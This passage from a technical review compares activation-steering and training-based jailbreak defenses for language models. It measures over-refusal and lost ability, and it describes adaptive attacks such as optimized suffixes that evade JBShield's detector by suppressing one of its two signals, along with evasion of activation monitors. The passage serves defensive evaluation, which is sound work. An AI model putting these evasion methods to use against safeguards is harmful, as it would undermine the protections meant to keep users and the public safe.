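| SafeSwitch | 78.8% | 48.0% | 73.8% | 34.8% |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 96.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 47.2% |
| CAST | 93.2% | 47.9% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| AdaSteer | 90.4% | 48.4% | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| SafeSwitch | 74.4% | 48.5% | 82.1% | 43.6% |
| ALTSTEER | 95.2% | 51.1% | 83.2% | 48.0% |

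With CAST, Qwen answered most of the harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous and followed ordinary instructions nearly as well as before, but it solved almost no math problems. SafeSwitch left Qwen's math ability almost intact but made it refuse many more XSTest prompts. Testing only refusals or only math would have made one of these defenses look safe to deploy.

Sheng and colleagues found the same collapse with CAST: all three of their models scored zero on both math sets. When they examined the gate on Llama, they found that most math problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers steering. Math problems resemble neither the harmful requests nor the everyday instructions used to set that threshold, so the side they fall on may be largely accidental. Canesse and colleagues built the gate from different harmful prompts and searched for a new threshold, which could explain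 why their version lowered MMLU scores so little.

The AdaSteer paper had tested the same Qwen model and reported a win rate of 48.4% on AlpacaEval, exactly what Kwon and colleagues found. But it measured usefulness only with AlpacaEval and two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, XSTest and OKTest. None of these was designed to test math, so they could not have revealed the fall from 82.9% to 7.4% on GSM8K.

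Kwon and colleagues were promoting ALTSTEER, and some of the competing methods might have done better with different settings. The collapse of CAST is more convincing than the other results because two research groups found it independently.

### Broken answers that count as helpful

A useless answer can pass a refusal test. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which a user wanted to learn the rules of kickball, and Qwen2.5-7B with Jailbreak Antidote replied with a fragment of database code. When asked for the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*, Llama-3.1-8B with the same defense began a list of influential books.

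AlpacaEval is better at detecting such failures. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, always-on steering lowered the win rate from 50% to 10.4% on Llama, 4.5% on Qwen and 3.5% on Gemma. The steered Qwen still answered 71.6% of XSTest, so its answers must have become much worse even where it didn't refuse. With AlphaSteer, the win rate stayed at 48% to 49% on all three models.

*AdaSteer* reports an even larger gap for ROSE, a defense that changes word probabilities instead of activations. With ROSE, Qwen answered 97% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the judge preferred its answers to the original model's on only 1% of ordinary instructions.

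PatchBench has the same limitation. It counts any reply to a harmless neighbor that isn't a refusal as an answer, even if the text is incoherent. The shares of harmless neighbors answered are therefore upper limits on the shares that received useful answers. The low score for always-on steering on Gemma might be even lower if the benchmark also checked answer quality.

### A larger model changes the ranking

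Canesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its 109 billion parameters for each token.

| Llama-4-Scout | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| Always-on steering | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |

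Here always-on steering caused some of the fewest false refusals and AlphaSteer caused the most. The unweighted average of the two columns is 78.5% for always-on steering, about the same as for AdaSteer (78.9%) and AlphaSteer (77.3%). The researchers take this as evidence that larger models face the same trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. That seems right, but the result also undermines any general ranking of the methods. Tuning may have resulted in weaker always-on steering here than on the smaller models. A fairer comparison would match the methods at the same level of protection.

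### How precise are the PatchBench scores?

WildGuard probably undercounts over-refusal slightly. When three people labeled 202 replies, WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 refusals that the majority identified and wrongly counted 4 of the other 124 replies as refusals. Canesse and colleagues argue that this bias affects all methods equally. That is plausible, but 202 replies across several models and methods are too few to check each combination.

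The choice of neighbors matters more. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, the average ranking of the four methods stayed the same, but some individual scores moved by about ten points. With CAST, the share of harmless neighbors answered fell from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma. On Qwen, always-on steering stopped slightly more harmful prompts than AlphaSteer with the first set of neighbors and slightly fewer with the second. Always-on steering caused large losses on the four smaller models with both sets, but a gap of a few points between two methods on one model is weak evidence that one is better.

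Each model's score is also based on only 50 failures, each with ten harmless neighbors. The ten neighbors of a failure resemble each other, so the 500 prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. For a score near 70%, the standard error would be about 2 points if all 500 were independent and 6.5 points if each group of ten counted as a single observation.

The score for harmful prompts measures refusal, not harm, so an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives some of the instructions might count as a success. The harmful variants are also fairly easy to recognize because they are rewordings, translations and misspellings rather than suffixes optimized against the model, and the researchers built the defenses with other prompts from the same benchmark. The results therefore do not show how well these methods stop unfamiliar attacks.

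The scores on harmless questions also don't predict how often ordinary users would be refused, because PatchBench consists of questions chosen to be close to harmful ones. Most people rarely ask such questions, though a security engineer or a crime novelist might ask them every day.

### Computing time and serving

Adding a vector takes very little computation. For an activation with D coordinates, always-on steering needs about D additions at each steered layer and token. CAST also computes a similarity score, which takes on the order of D more operations. Sheng and colleagues' formula for AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a D × D matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, where D is 4,096, this takes about 17 million multiplications per layer for each token. Steering 16 layers would take about 270 million, or roughly 3% of the multiplications the 8-billion-parameter model already does per token.

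AlphaSteer's matrix has the form rwᵀ, as shown earlier, so the defender can compute the number w·h and multiply r by it instead of multiplying h by the full matrix. That takes about 8,000 multiplications per layer instead of 17 million and requires storing only two vectors per layer.

Methods that make the model process additional text cost far more, as with the slowdowns of about 20% for NeuroArmor and 48% for SafeProbing.

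*AdaSteer* compares the total running time of several defenses with that of the original model, processing 64 prompts at once where the method allows it. AdaSteer is among the faster defenses in this comparison. But time per token is a fairer measure than total time, because a defense that refuses often can finish sooner just by generating less text. A refusal of ten words takes much less time to generate than an answer of several hundred.

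These figures leave out some of the difficulty of running a defense for many users. Serving software such as vLLM groups requests from different users into batches, and the requests in a batch may need different steering. But if the defense adds αr at every token position for every request, the developer can store αr in the model as a constant added to a layer's output, and the software needs no special support for steering.

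Conditional and adaptive methods are harder to integrate because the software has to read activations while the model runs, keep a separate decision or strength for each request, and apply the right edit to each one in the batch. The arithmetic still takes little compute, but the developer may have to modify the serving code. Servers also often process a common system prompt once and reuse the resulting keys and values for many users. A defense that edits those prompt tokens differently for each request prevents this reuse. Sheng, Kwon and their colleagues ran their experiments with Transformers, a general-purpose software library, on a single GPU, so their results don't show how much these complications would slow a busy service.

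The ability tests in these studies also consist mainly of single questions with fairly short answers, and Kwon and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens. An AI agent uses tools and works through a task in many steps, so there are more chances for a false refusal. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2% chance of a false refusal, the chance of at least one during the task would be about 64%. A small loss on XSTest could therefore make an agent much less reliable. Long chains of reasoning pose a similar problem, since always-on steering can disturb every token and an early mistake can carry through to the answer. Sheng and colleagues say AlphaSteer's effectiveness is still unknown on some systems, including large reasoning models.

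## Attackers who know the defense

Most of the tests described so far used jailbreaks taken from public collections or optimized against a model without the defense. Real attackers can respond to a refusal by trying something else. Testing on a fixed list of jailbreaks omits this, so it usually makes a defense look stronger than it is.

JBShield looks for a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" signal in the activations and then corrects them. In Derya and Sunar's figures for Llama-3-8B, its detector caught 77% to 100% of the prompts from nine standard attacks, but almost none of the suffixes they optimized to evade it.

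The worked example of always-on steering helps explain the gap. There, the model refuses when a prompt's refusal score is above 5. Someone who optimizes a suffix against the undefended model can stop once the score drops to 4.5, because the model then answers. Steering that adds 3 raises the score to 7.5, so the model refuses and the defense appears to work. But the attacker had no reason to push the score any lower. Someone optimizing against the steered model would continue until the score before steering fell below 2, if the search could get that far.

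Researchers call an attack designed or optimized with knowledge of the defense an adaptive attack. (In "adaptive steering", the word describes the defense instead.)

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with the least access can only send prompts and read replies. This is enough for attacks such as PAIR, which revise the prompt after each refusal. When PAIR runs against the steered model, it adjusts to the defense even if the attacker doesn't know there is one. The attack is limited by the number of queries the attacker can make, which a company can reduce by blocking suspicious accounts.

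An attacker at the next level also knows the steering vector. Keeping the vector secret offers little protection if the company uses an open model and a published recipe, because anyone can run similar prompts through the same model and compute a similar vector. The attacker can then estimate how the defense will respond to a prompt on their own machine, without sending the company suspicious queries.

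An attacker with white-box access, the highest level, can compute gradients through the steered model, including any detector. This requires the model's weights, the steering code and its settings, which customers of a hosted model do not ordinarily have. But if a service runs a well-known open model with a published defense, an attacker can build a copy and optimize a suffix on it.

The tests below mostly assume white-box access. The attacker can read everything but change only the prompt.

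### Tests by the defenders

Sheng and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, giving the attack full access to the steering. The table compares the share of attacks that each version resisted with the share it resisted in their main test, which used the same attack prompts for every defense.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58% | 57.5% |
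| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% |

A fifth of the adaptive attacks succeeded against the fixed vector, which had looked unbeatable in the ordinary test. In the main test, the model with this vector had refused almost all of XSTest's harmless questions. If the adaptive test used the same steering strength, a short search could still jailbreak a model that refused nearly everything.

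AlphaSteer, which sets the steering strength for each prompt, lost only 1.5 points. Sheng and colleagues credit its more complex geometry, which they say slows the search and leaves it with a higher loss. After 200 steps, the loss was 1.78 with AlphaSteer, 1.55 with the fixed vector and 1.28 without a defense. Slowing the search is useful, but a longer search might find more successful attacks. Derya and Sunar allowed three times as many steps in their tests.

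Cipher prompts worked better than GCG on this model, although nobody had optimized them against AlphaSteer. They got past it 37% of the time in the main test, compared with 4.5% for the adaptive GCG suffixes, so an attacker who knew the defense well would choose the cipher.

Chen and colleagues, who trained their defense on simulated jailbreaks, tested it on Mistral-7B against two adaptive versions of GCG. The first optimized the suffix through the steered model, and the second also used the network that computes the steering. The results are StrongREJECT ratings, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

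| Mistral-7B | StrongREJECT score | Final loss of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.3% | 0.33 |
| Steering, ordinary GCG | 7.1% | not applicable |
| Steering, adaptive GCG | 12.6% | 0.96 |
| Steering, adaptive GCG that accounts for the push | 15.5% | 0.82 |

The harm score more than doubled once the attack accounted for the steering, although it was still only about a quarter of the undefended level. The second attack also reached a lower loss than the first, so the first had evidently missed better suffixes. Both attacks may have missed others.

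The design of this defense is another reason to suspect this. The push follows the slope of a small ReLU network, whose output is piecewise linear, so both the slope and the push are constant within each piece. The gradients that GCG uses to shortlist replacements therefore contain almost no information about how changing the suffix would change the push. GCG can still find such changes by trial and error because it runs the shortlisted candidates through the model. But if part of the apparent robustness comes from unhelpful gradients, as it may, a search that relied on them less could do better.

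Bosco and Srinivasan optimized suffixes through their gated defense on Falcon-Mamba-7B. The detector still fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and 1.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15.0% without the gate. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.0% rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. Returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired would have stopped the one successful attack.

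The 1.0% looks less impressive next to the other attacks they tried on the same model:

| Attack on Falcon-Mamba-7B | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Suffix optimized without gradients | 97.5% | 6.5% |
| GCG through the model | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Suffix optimized through the gate | 15.0% | 1.0% |

The adaptive attack was the weakest of the four, both with and without the gate. An attacker who knows the defense should never do worse than one who doesn't, since they can always use an attack that ignores it. When an adaptive attack does worse than a simple template, the most likely explanation is that the attack is poor. Role play succeeded 30% of the time against this gate, so the best estimate of a knowledgeable attacker's success rate is at least 30%.

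The same adaptive attack did weaken the detector on a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan present this contrast as a strength of the gate on Falcon-Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. But even without a defense, GCG, which uses gradients to search for adversarial suffixes, succeeded 22% of the time on Falcon-Mamba, compared with 41% on Mistral-7B. The detector may have held up partly because this kind of search is less effective on Falcon-Mamba.

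### The re-test of JBShield

JBShield's developers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. According to Derya and Sunar, the original paper does not describe the attack in detail, and its code was not public when they wrote. In May 2026 they published their own test, in which the attacker knew the model's weights and the detector's directions and thresholds. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, allowed up to 600 optimization steps for each, and judged the answers with the classifier from Sorry-Bench.

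Their search produced suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests in the main test. Up to 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) succeeded against the detector and up to 27 (30.7%) against the steering component, an increase from zero in both cases.

The researchers then recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts and repeated the attack on each version:

| Examples per group | Suffixes produced | Success against detector | Requests, of 100 | Success against steering | Requests, of 100 |
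|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 59.0% | 52 | 32.9% | 29 |
| 20 | 87 | 43.6% | 38 | 26.4% | 23 |
| 30 | 88 | 53.4% | 47 | 30.7% | 27 |
| 40 | 92 | 64.1% | 59 | 38.0% | 35 |
| 50 | 89 | 53.9% | 48 | 32.5% | 29 |

More calibration data did not reliably help, which suggests that the weakness lies in the design. JBShield flags a prompt only if both of its signals are above their thresholds, so an attacker has to suppress just one. For every suffix in this table, the same signal was below its threshold and the other was above.

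This also explains why the steering component did better than the detector. Derya and Sunar describe each signal as triggering its own correction to the activations, so the correction for the remaining signal could still run. It apparently stopped about 20 of the 47 attacks that got past the detector.

A rule that flagged a prompt when either signal was high would have caught all these suffixes, but it might also flag harmless prompts more often. The search didn't need to suppress the second signal once the first was low, so finding out whether an attack can suppress both would require a new attack on the revised rule.

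The re-test covers only one model and one kind of attack, optimized suffixes, and it assumes white-box access. It therefore doesn't measure how often someone who could only send queries would get past JBShield. But it still shows that the original 0% was not a reliable estimate of what an informed attacker could do.

### An attack aimed at the wrong target

Derya and Sunar's first version of the attack ignored the detector. It produced 98 suffixes, only six of which both escaped detection and obtained a harmful answer. With other settings, the success rate was between 1% and about 3%. If they had stopped there, their white-box test, with a budget of 600 steps, would have appeared to confirm JBShield's robustness.

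The next version took the detector into account and broke 47 requests, and the final version also broke 47. The paper presents the final version as an improvement because its success rate rose from 50.0% to 53.4%, but the rate rose only because the search produced 88 suffixes instead of 94. The large gain came from changing the attack's objective, while its access to the model and maximum number of steps stayed the same.

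*CounterSteer* (September 2026) warns about this problem in research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A failed attack is weak evidence that the defense works, because the attack may have been aimed at the wrong target. A test that reports only the attacker's access and budget omits a third condition, the attack's target, which accounted for the difference between 6 successes and 47 in the JBShield case.

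### A replacement for JBShield

Derya and Sunar propose a different detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then compares these with the typical patterns for plain harmful and harmless prompts, and flags any prompt that fits neither.

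With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 of the suffixes the researchers had created against JBShield. They then designed two attacks on RTV itself, again with full knowledge of the defense and up to 600 steps. These succeeded on 4% and 7% of requests. The researchers argue that suppressing refusal conflicts with avoiding detection, because it moves the 15 numbers away from the normal pattern for harmless prompts.

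They also report that the stronger attack took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield, an average of 514.5 compared with 39.6. This comparison is probably unfair, because the JBShield average seems to leave out failed searches while the RTV average includes them. The attack on JBShield produced no suffix for 12 of 100 requests, and if those searches used all 600 steps, they alone would bring its average to 72. Counting the failures in both cases would reduce the ratio to about five.

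RTV is also worse than JBShield at recognizing some ordinary attacks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 97%. JBShield has an advantage because it was calibrated on examples of each attack, but an attacker facing RTV could still use PAIR, which requires no gradients and no knowledge of the defense. The 7% figure measures resistance only to optimized suffixes on Llama-3-8B.

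Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that optimized inputs can evade monitors of a model's internal activations, which is also a reason for caution about this whole class of detector. Derya and Sunar note that those attacks changed the model's numerical inputs directly, whereas their own changed only the text. They leave open whether RTV would withstand attacks on the numerical inputs.

### What a convincing test needs

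A test should first establish that the attack is strong. The attack should break the undefended model most of the time and do at least as well against the defense as attacks that ignore it. The adaptive attack on Falcon-Mamba met neither condition. If the defense has a detector, researchers should also check whether the attack can evade the detector alone and whether it can produce harmful answers with the detector off. These checks help explain a failure.

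An attack should run until more steps or queries no longer raise its success rate. Researchers can find this point by plotting the success rate against the number of steps or queries, and they can restart the search from several different suffixes. The search against AlphaSteer stopped after 200 steps, which may have been too early. The headline results for Mistral-7B and Falcon-Mamba omit the number of steps, which makes them difficult to compare with the others.

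More steps will not help an attacker much if the search method is unsuitable. In the stronger attack on RTV, successful searches took 181 steps on average, while most failed searches used nearly the whole budget. This suggests that some requests were easy and that running the same search for longer would have added few successes, though a different kind of attack might have added more.

All the adaptive attacks in this section optimized a suffix. A convincing test would also run PAIR or a similar method live against the steered model, and include role play, ciphers, translations and multi-turn conversations. It should count a request as broken if any of these attacks works, because an attacker needs only one. The average success rate across ten attacks can be as low as 10% even when every request is broken, if one attack always works and the other nine always fail.

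The test should also include human red-teamers, who try to break the model by hand. Automated attacks search in ways their designers chose in advance, while a person can notice something unexpected in a reply and change approach. Someone who saw Falcon-Mamba drift back into character after a disclaimer would know that the refusal was fragile, but an automated attack might record a refusal and move on. The testers need enough time and a reason to succeed, such as payment for each new way past the defense.

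The defender must also fix all settings before the attack begins and use the same ones to measure over-refusal and ability. Otherwise, the defender could measure safety with a strong setting and helpfulness with a weak one. Evaluators should report how many requests the attackers tried, including those for which the search produced nothing. They should also check the answers for harm and coherence, since about half of the suffixes that got past JBShield's detector did not lead to an answer that the judge considered unsafe.

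Finally, people who did not develop the defense should run at least one of the tests. Developers know their system best, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack that makes their own method look bad. An outside team has the opposite incentive, and it can work faster if the developers release their code, including code for attacks that failed. Derya and Sunar were outsiders when they attacked JBShield, but not when they tested RTV, so RTV's 7% still needs the kind of outside check they gave JBShield's 0%.

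## Steering compared with training the model

A developer who can edit a model's activations can usually change its weights too. They can train the model on jailbreaks, but this tends to work best against the attacks used in training. For example, R2D2 is a version of Mistral-7B trained against GCG suffixes. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded against R2D2 8% of the time and PAIR 60%. Newer methods therefore train on activations, because all these attacks have to act through them.

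### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target harmful answers instead of harmful prompts. The model must pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever jailbreak is used, and training changes those states so that the model can't continue writing the text.

Zou and colleagues freeze the original model and train a copy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Both models read the same texts, and training minimizes

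L = c_s max(0, cos(h_new(x_harm), h_old(x_harm))) + c_r |h_new(x_safe) − h_old(x_safe)|

The first term makes the copy's activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. For example, an activation of (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

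The disrupted model often produces nonsense instead of a refusal. If the original model already refuses harmful requests, Zou and colleagues delete the requests from the training data and keep only the harmful answers. Otherwise, the activations would represent refusal, and training would disrupt refusal instead.

The attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and nine attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 0.1 out of 10. PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral. The harmless training data also included XSTest, so XSTest isn't an independent test of over-refusal for these models.

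Training can also fail. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later broke these models 100% of the time with an improved attack on their numerical inputs, which requires access to the weights. Park and colleagues tested circuit breakers against a simple rewording, the past-tense jailbreak, and found that results depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 42% to zero, but refusals of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 84.8%. The success rate fell much less on the other three models, from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 38% to 36% on Gemma-2-9B and from 28% to 20% on OLMo-2-7B.

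### Training against steered activations

Latent adversarial training uses something close to steering as the attack. For each harmful request x, it searches for a change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then updates the weights θ so that the model refuses despite that change:

minimize over θ: −log p_θ(refusal | x, δ*)

Here δ* is the change, no longer than a fixed limit ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies these changes at four layers, and only to prompt tokens. Its full loss also trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely, and it includes training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other behavior.

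The baseline was ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The latent version also includes similar attacks on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | Prefilled answer | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

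The first three columns are attack success rates. Ordinary refusal training made PAIR more successful. The latent version reduced all three rates but also lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. The researchers still found working jailbreaks by hand.

*Refusal feature adversarial training* takes a cheaper route. Its attack is the ablation described at the start, which removes the refusal direction from the activations. The model has to learn to refuse anyway, so in its simplest form the loss is

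L = −log p_θ(refusal | x, with h replaced by h − r̂(r̂ᵀh))

This avoids a separate search for δ on every prompt. However, zero isn't always the right value for the removed component. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that harmless activations in Llama-3-8B are not centered near zero along this direction. Setting the component to zero may therefore fail to stop refusal and may produce activations the model never normally has. The paper also reports that trained models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal because few exam questions sound dangerous.

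### Data, cost and control

Most steering methods need only prompts, while circuit breakers and latent adversarial training also need harmful answers, which someone has to write or generate. Sheshadri and colleagues generated theirs with Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to be helpful.

Computing a steering vector also takes less time than training the model. Fitting AlphaSteer took 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues report training runs of up to 12 hours. But 12 hours on one GPU is not a major expense for a company that trains language models. Latent adversarial training also used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, an older form of adversarial training, so R2D2 is a poor guide to how much compute newer methods need.

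A developer can easily adjust steering or switch it off, even for a single user. For example, it could use weaker steering for a security company than for the general public. LoRA training offers some of the same flexibility, because the developer can store the added matrices separately and remove them later, but it doesn't automatically provide a well-tested range of strengths.

Training has a clear advantage when other people run the model. They can leave out a steering vector, but a trained defense is part of the weights they download. Zou and colleagues tested one trained defense, circuit breakers, against an attack that edits activations to make the model comply. It cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 91.2% to 8.7%. Those figures may overstate the protection, since Schwinn's stronger attack requires the same access. Someone with the weights could also try to remove the defense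 through further training.

### CC-Delta against the trained defenses

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta, their steering method based on sparse autoencoder features, with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The table gives each method's safety scores on 12 attacks, along with its scores for instruction following, MMLU and fluency. The CC-Delta results use the safest setting that lowered none of the last three scores by more than 10 points.

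| Model and defense | Safety | Instructions | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 56.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| CC-Delta | 70.5 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 87.4 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 3.3 |
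| Latent adversarial training | 99.3 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 67.5 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| CC-Delta | 74.1 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 74.3 | 85.3 | 68.4 | 99.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 99.8 | 17.4 | 58.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 53.3 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| CC-Delta | 70.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 86.2 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 79.5 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

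The paper rates circuit breakers poorly because of their low fluency, but it measures fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are designed to disrupt. Fluency aside, circuit breakers matched CC-Delta on safety on Llama and beat it on instruction following. On Qwen, latent adversarial training beat CC-Delta on every measure except MMLU, where it was one point behind.

On the Gemma models, the trained defenses were much safer than CC-Delta but lost far more instruction-following ability. CC-Delta can also reach safety scores of about 99, but its fluency and instruction following then collapse. Its main advantage is that a developer can choose a milder setting, while each trained model has only one.

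The comparison wasn't equal, because the trained defenses used about twice as much data as CC-Delta, while CC-Delta had learned from five of the 12 attacks. Assogba and colleagues also trained the circuit breakers for longer than the original recipe because their models seemed to need it. Different training settings might have done less damage to Gemma.

### A comparison with more over-refusal

Chen and colleagues compared the same two trained defenses with their own steering method, which learns from simulated jailbreaks. They measured harm with StrongREJECT across six attacks and over-refusal with OR-Bench.

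| Model | Harm, circuit breakers | Harm, latent training | Harm, steering | Over-refusal, circuit breakers | Over-refusal, latent training | Over-refusal, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 49.0% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 83.3% | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 35.5% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

All three defenses gave similar protection, but the trained models wrongly refused many more harmless prompts. Part of this gap probably arises because Chen and colleagues trained their steering on prompts from OR-Bench, the same benchmark they used to test over-refusal.

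Assogba and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested about 16,000 prompts per setting from OR-Bench, which their method had not trained on. They report that CC-Delta and the dense steering vector balanced safety and over-refusal substantially better than the other baselines, including both trained defenses. These trained defenses therefore seem likely to cause more over-refusal than steering, though probably by less than the table suggests.

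### AttentionSwitch against ordinary fine-tuning

Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch, which rescales attention heads, with fine-tuning on the same 30 or 120 samples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA changes only the attention layers' output matrices here. These are unweighted averages over five models:

| Defense and number of samples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary instructions answered | XSTest refused | MMLU |
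|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7% |
| AttentionSwitch, 30 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 57.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, 30 | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% | 32.4% |
| LoRA, 30 | 95.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 41.8% |
| AttentionSwitch, 120 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 13.0% | 57.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, 120 | 98.7% | 25.6% | 83.8% | 32.2% |
| LoRA, 120 | 88.0% | 61.1% | 40.8% | 25.9% |

AttentionSwitch looks far better than fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models are a weak baseline. Of the 20 fine-tuning runs, 13 ended with an MMLU score of about 23% to 25%, no better than guessing, so those models had largely stopped working. Obidov and colleagues tuned their settings on a small validation set, but fine-tuning for refusal doesn't normally have this effect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse without changing its MMLU score. They used more data and penalized departures from the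 original model's behavior on ordinary conversations.

The runs in which the model remained usable are more informative. With 30 samples, LoRA on Gemma-3-27B stopped every attack in the test and lowered the MMLU score from 72.2% to 67.3%. The model still answered 96.2% of ordinary instructions, but it refused 23.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 4.4% under AttentionSwitch. On Vicuna-13B, LoRA also stopped every attack and barely changed the MMLU score, but the model answered only 80.6% of ordinary instructions, compared with 95.4%. AttentionSwitch therefore has an advantage when data is scarce, but the advantage is much smaller than it appears from the averages.

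AttentionSwitch also trained faster, taking an average of 63 seconds on 30 samples, compared with 107 for LoRA and 153 for full fine-tuning. When GCG and PAIR could adapt to the defended model, AttentionSwitch rejected 85% of attacks on average, compared with 59% for the undefended models. That test didn't include either kind of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether steering or fine-tuning better resists an attacker who can adapt to the defense.

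### Is a fixed vector just a change of bias?

Many neural network layers compute Wa + b, where a is the input, W a matrix of weights and b a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

(Wa + b) + αr = Wa + (b + αr)

Always-on steering with a fixed vector at every token position is therefore the same as changing the layer's bias, b. If the layer has no bias, as in many language models, the developer can add one. CC-Delta is also equivalent to a bias change because it reduces to one fixed vector. Training that can change b could in principle find the same setting or a better one.

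Training may fail to find a good solution even when one exists. Full fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights, and with only 30 examples it can easily settle on values that fit those examples but ruin the model. Steering prevents much of this by restricting the change to one direction, although a developer can also restrict training, for instance by training only the biases.

Changing a bias can't reproduce prompt-dependent steering, because a bias adds the same vector for every prompt. AlphaSteer, for example, adds λ(w·h)r, which varies with the activation h. In Obidov and colleagues' tests, prompt-dependent multipliers also stopped more attacks than fixed ones. However, a trained model also responds differently to different prompts. A detector that controls a steering vector is in effect a small extra layer, and training could learn something similar, so the advantage of steering over training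 is practical.

Part of that advantage is speed, since a developer who learns of a new jailbreak could add examples and refit AlphaSteer within minutes. But they would still have to test the result for over-refusal, lost ability and vulnerability to other jailbreaks, which would probably take longer than the fitting. Full fine-tuning on 120 samples took only about ten minutes in Obidov and colleagues' study, so the time saved may not matter much for small updates.

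### Combining steering and training

ASGuard uses the rescaling of attention heads as a temporary aid to fine-tuning. Compared with the stronger of Park and colleagues' two ordinary fine-tuning runs, it caused less over-refusal:

| Model and training | Past-tense attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% |
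| OLMo-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 8% | 91.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B, ASGuard | 9% | 69.2% |

On OLMo, the protection was almost the same, which makes the lower over-refusal more convincing. On Qwen, ASGuard provided somewhat less protection. With milder fine-tuning, Qwen refused only 38.8% of the harmless prompts, but the attack success rate was still 47%.

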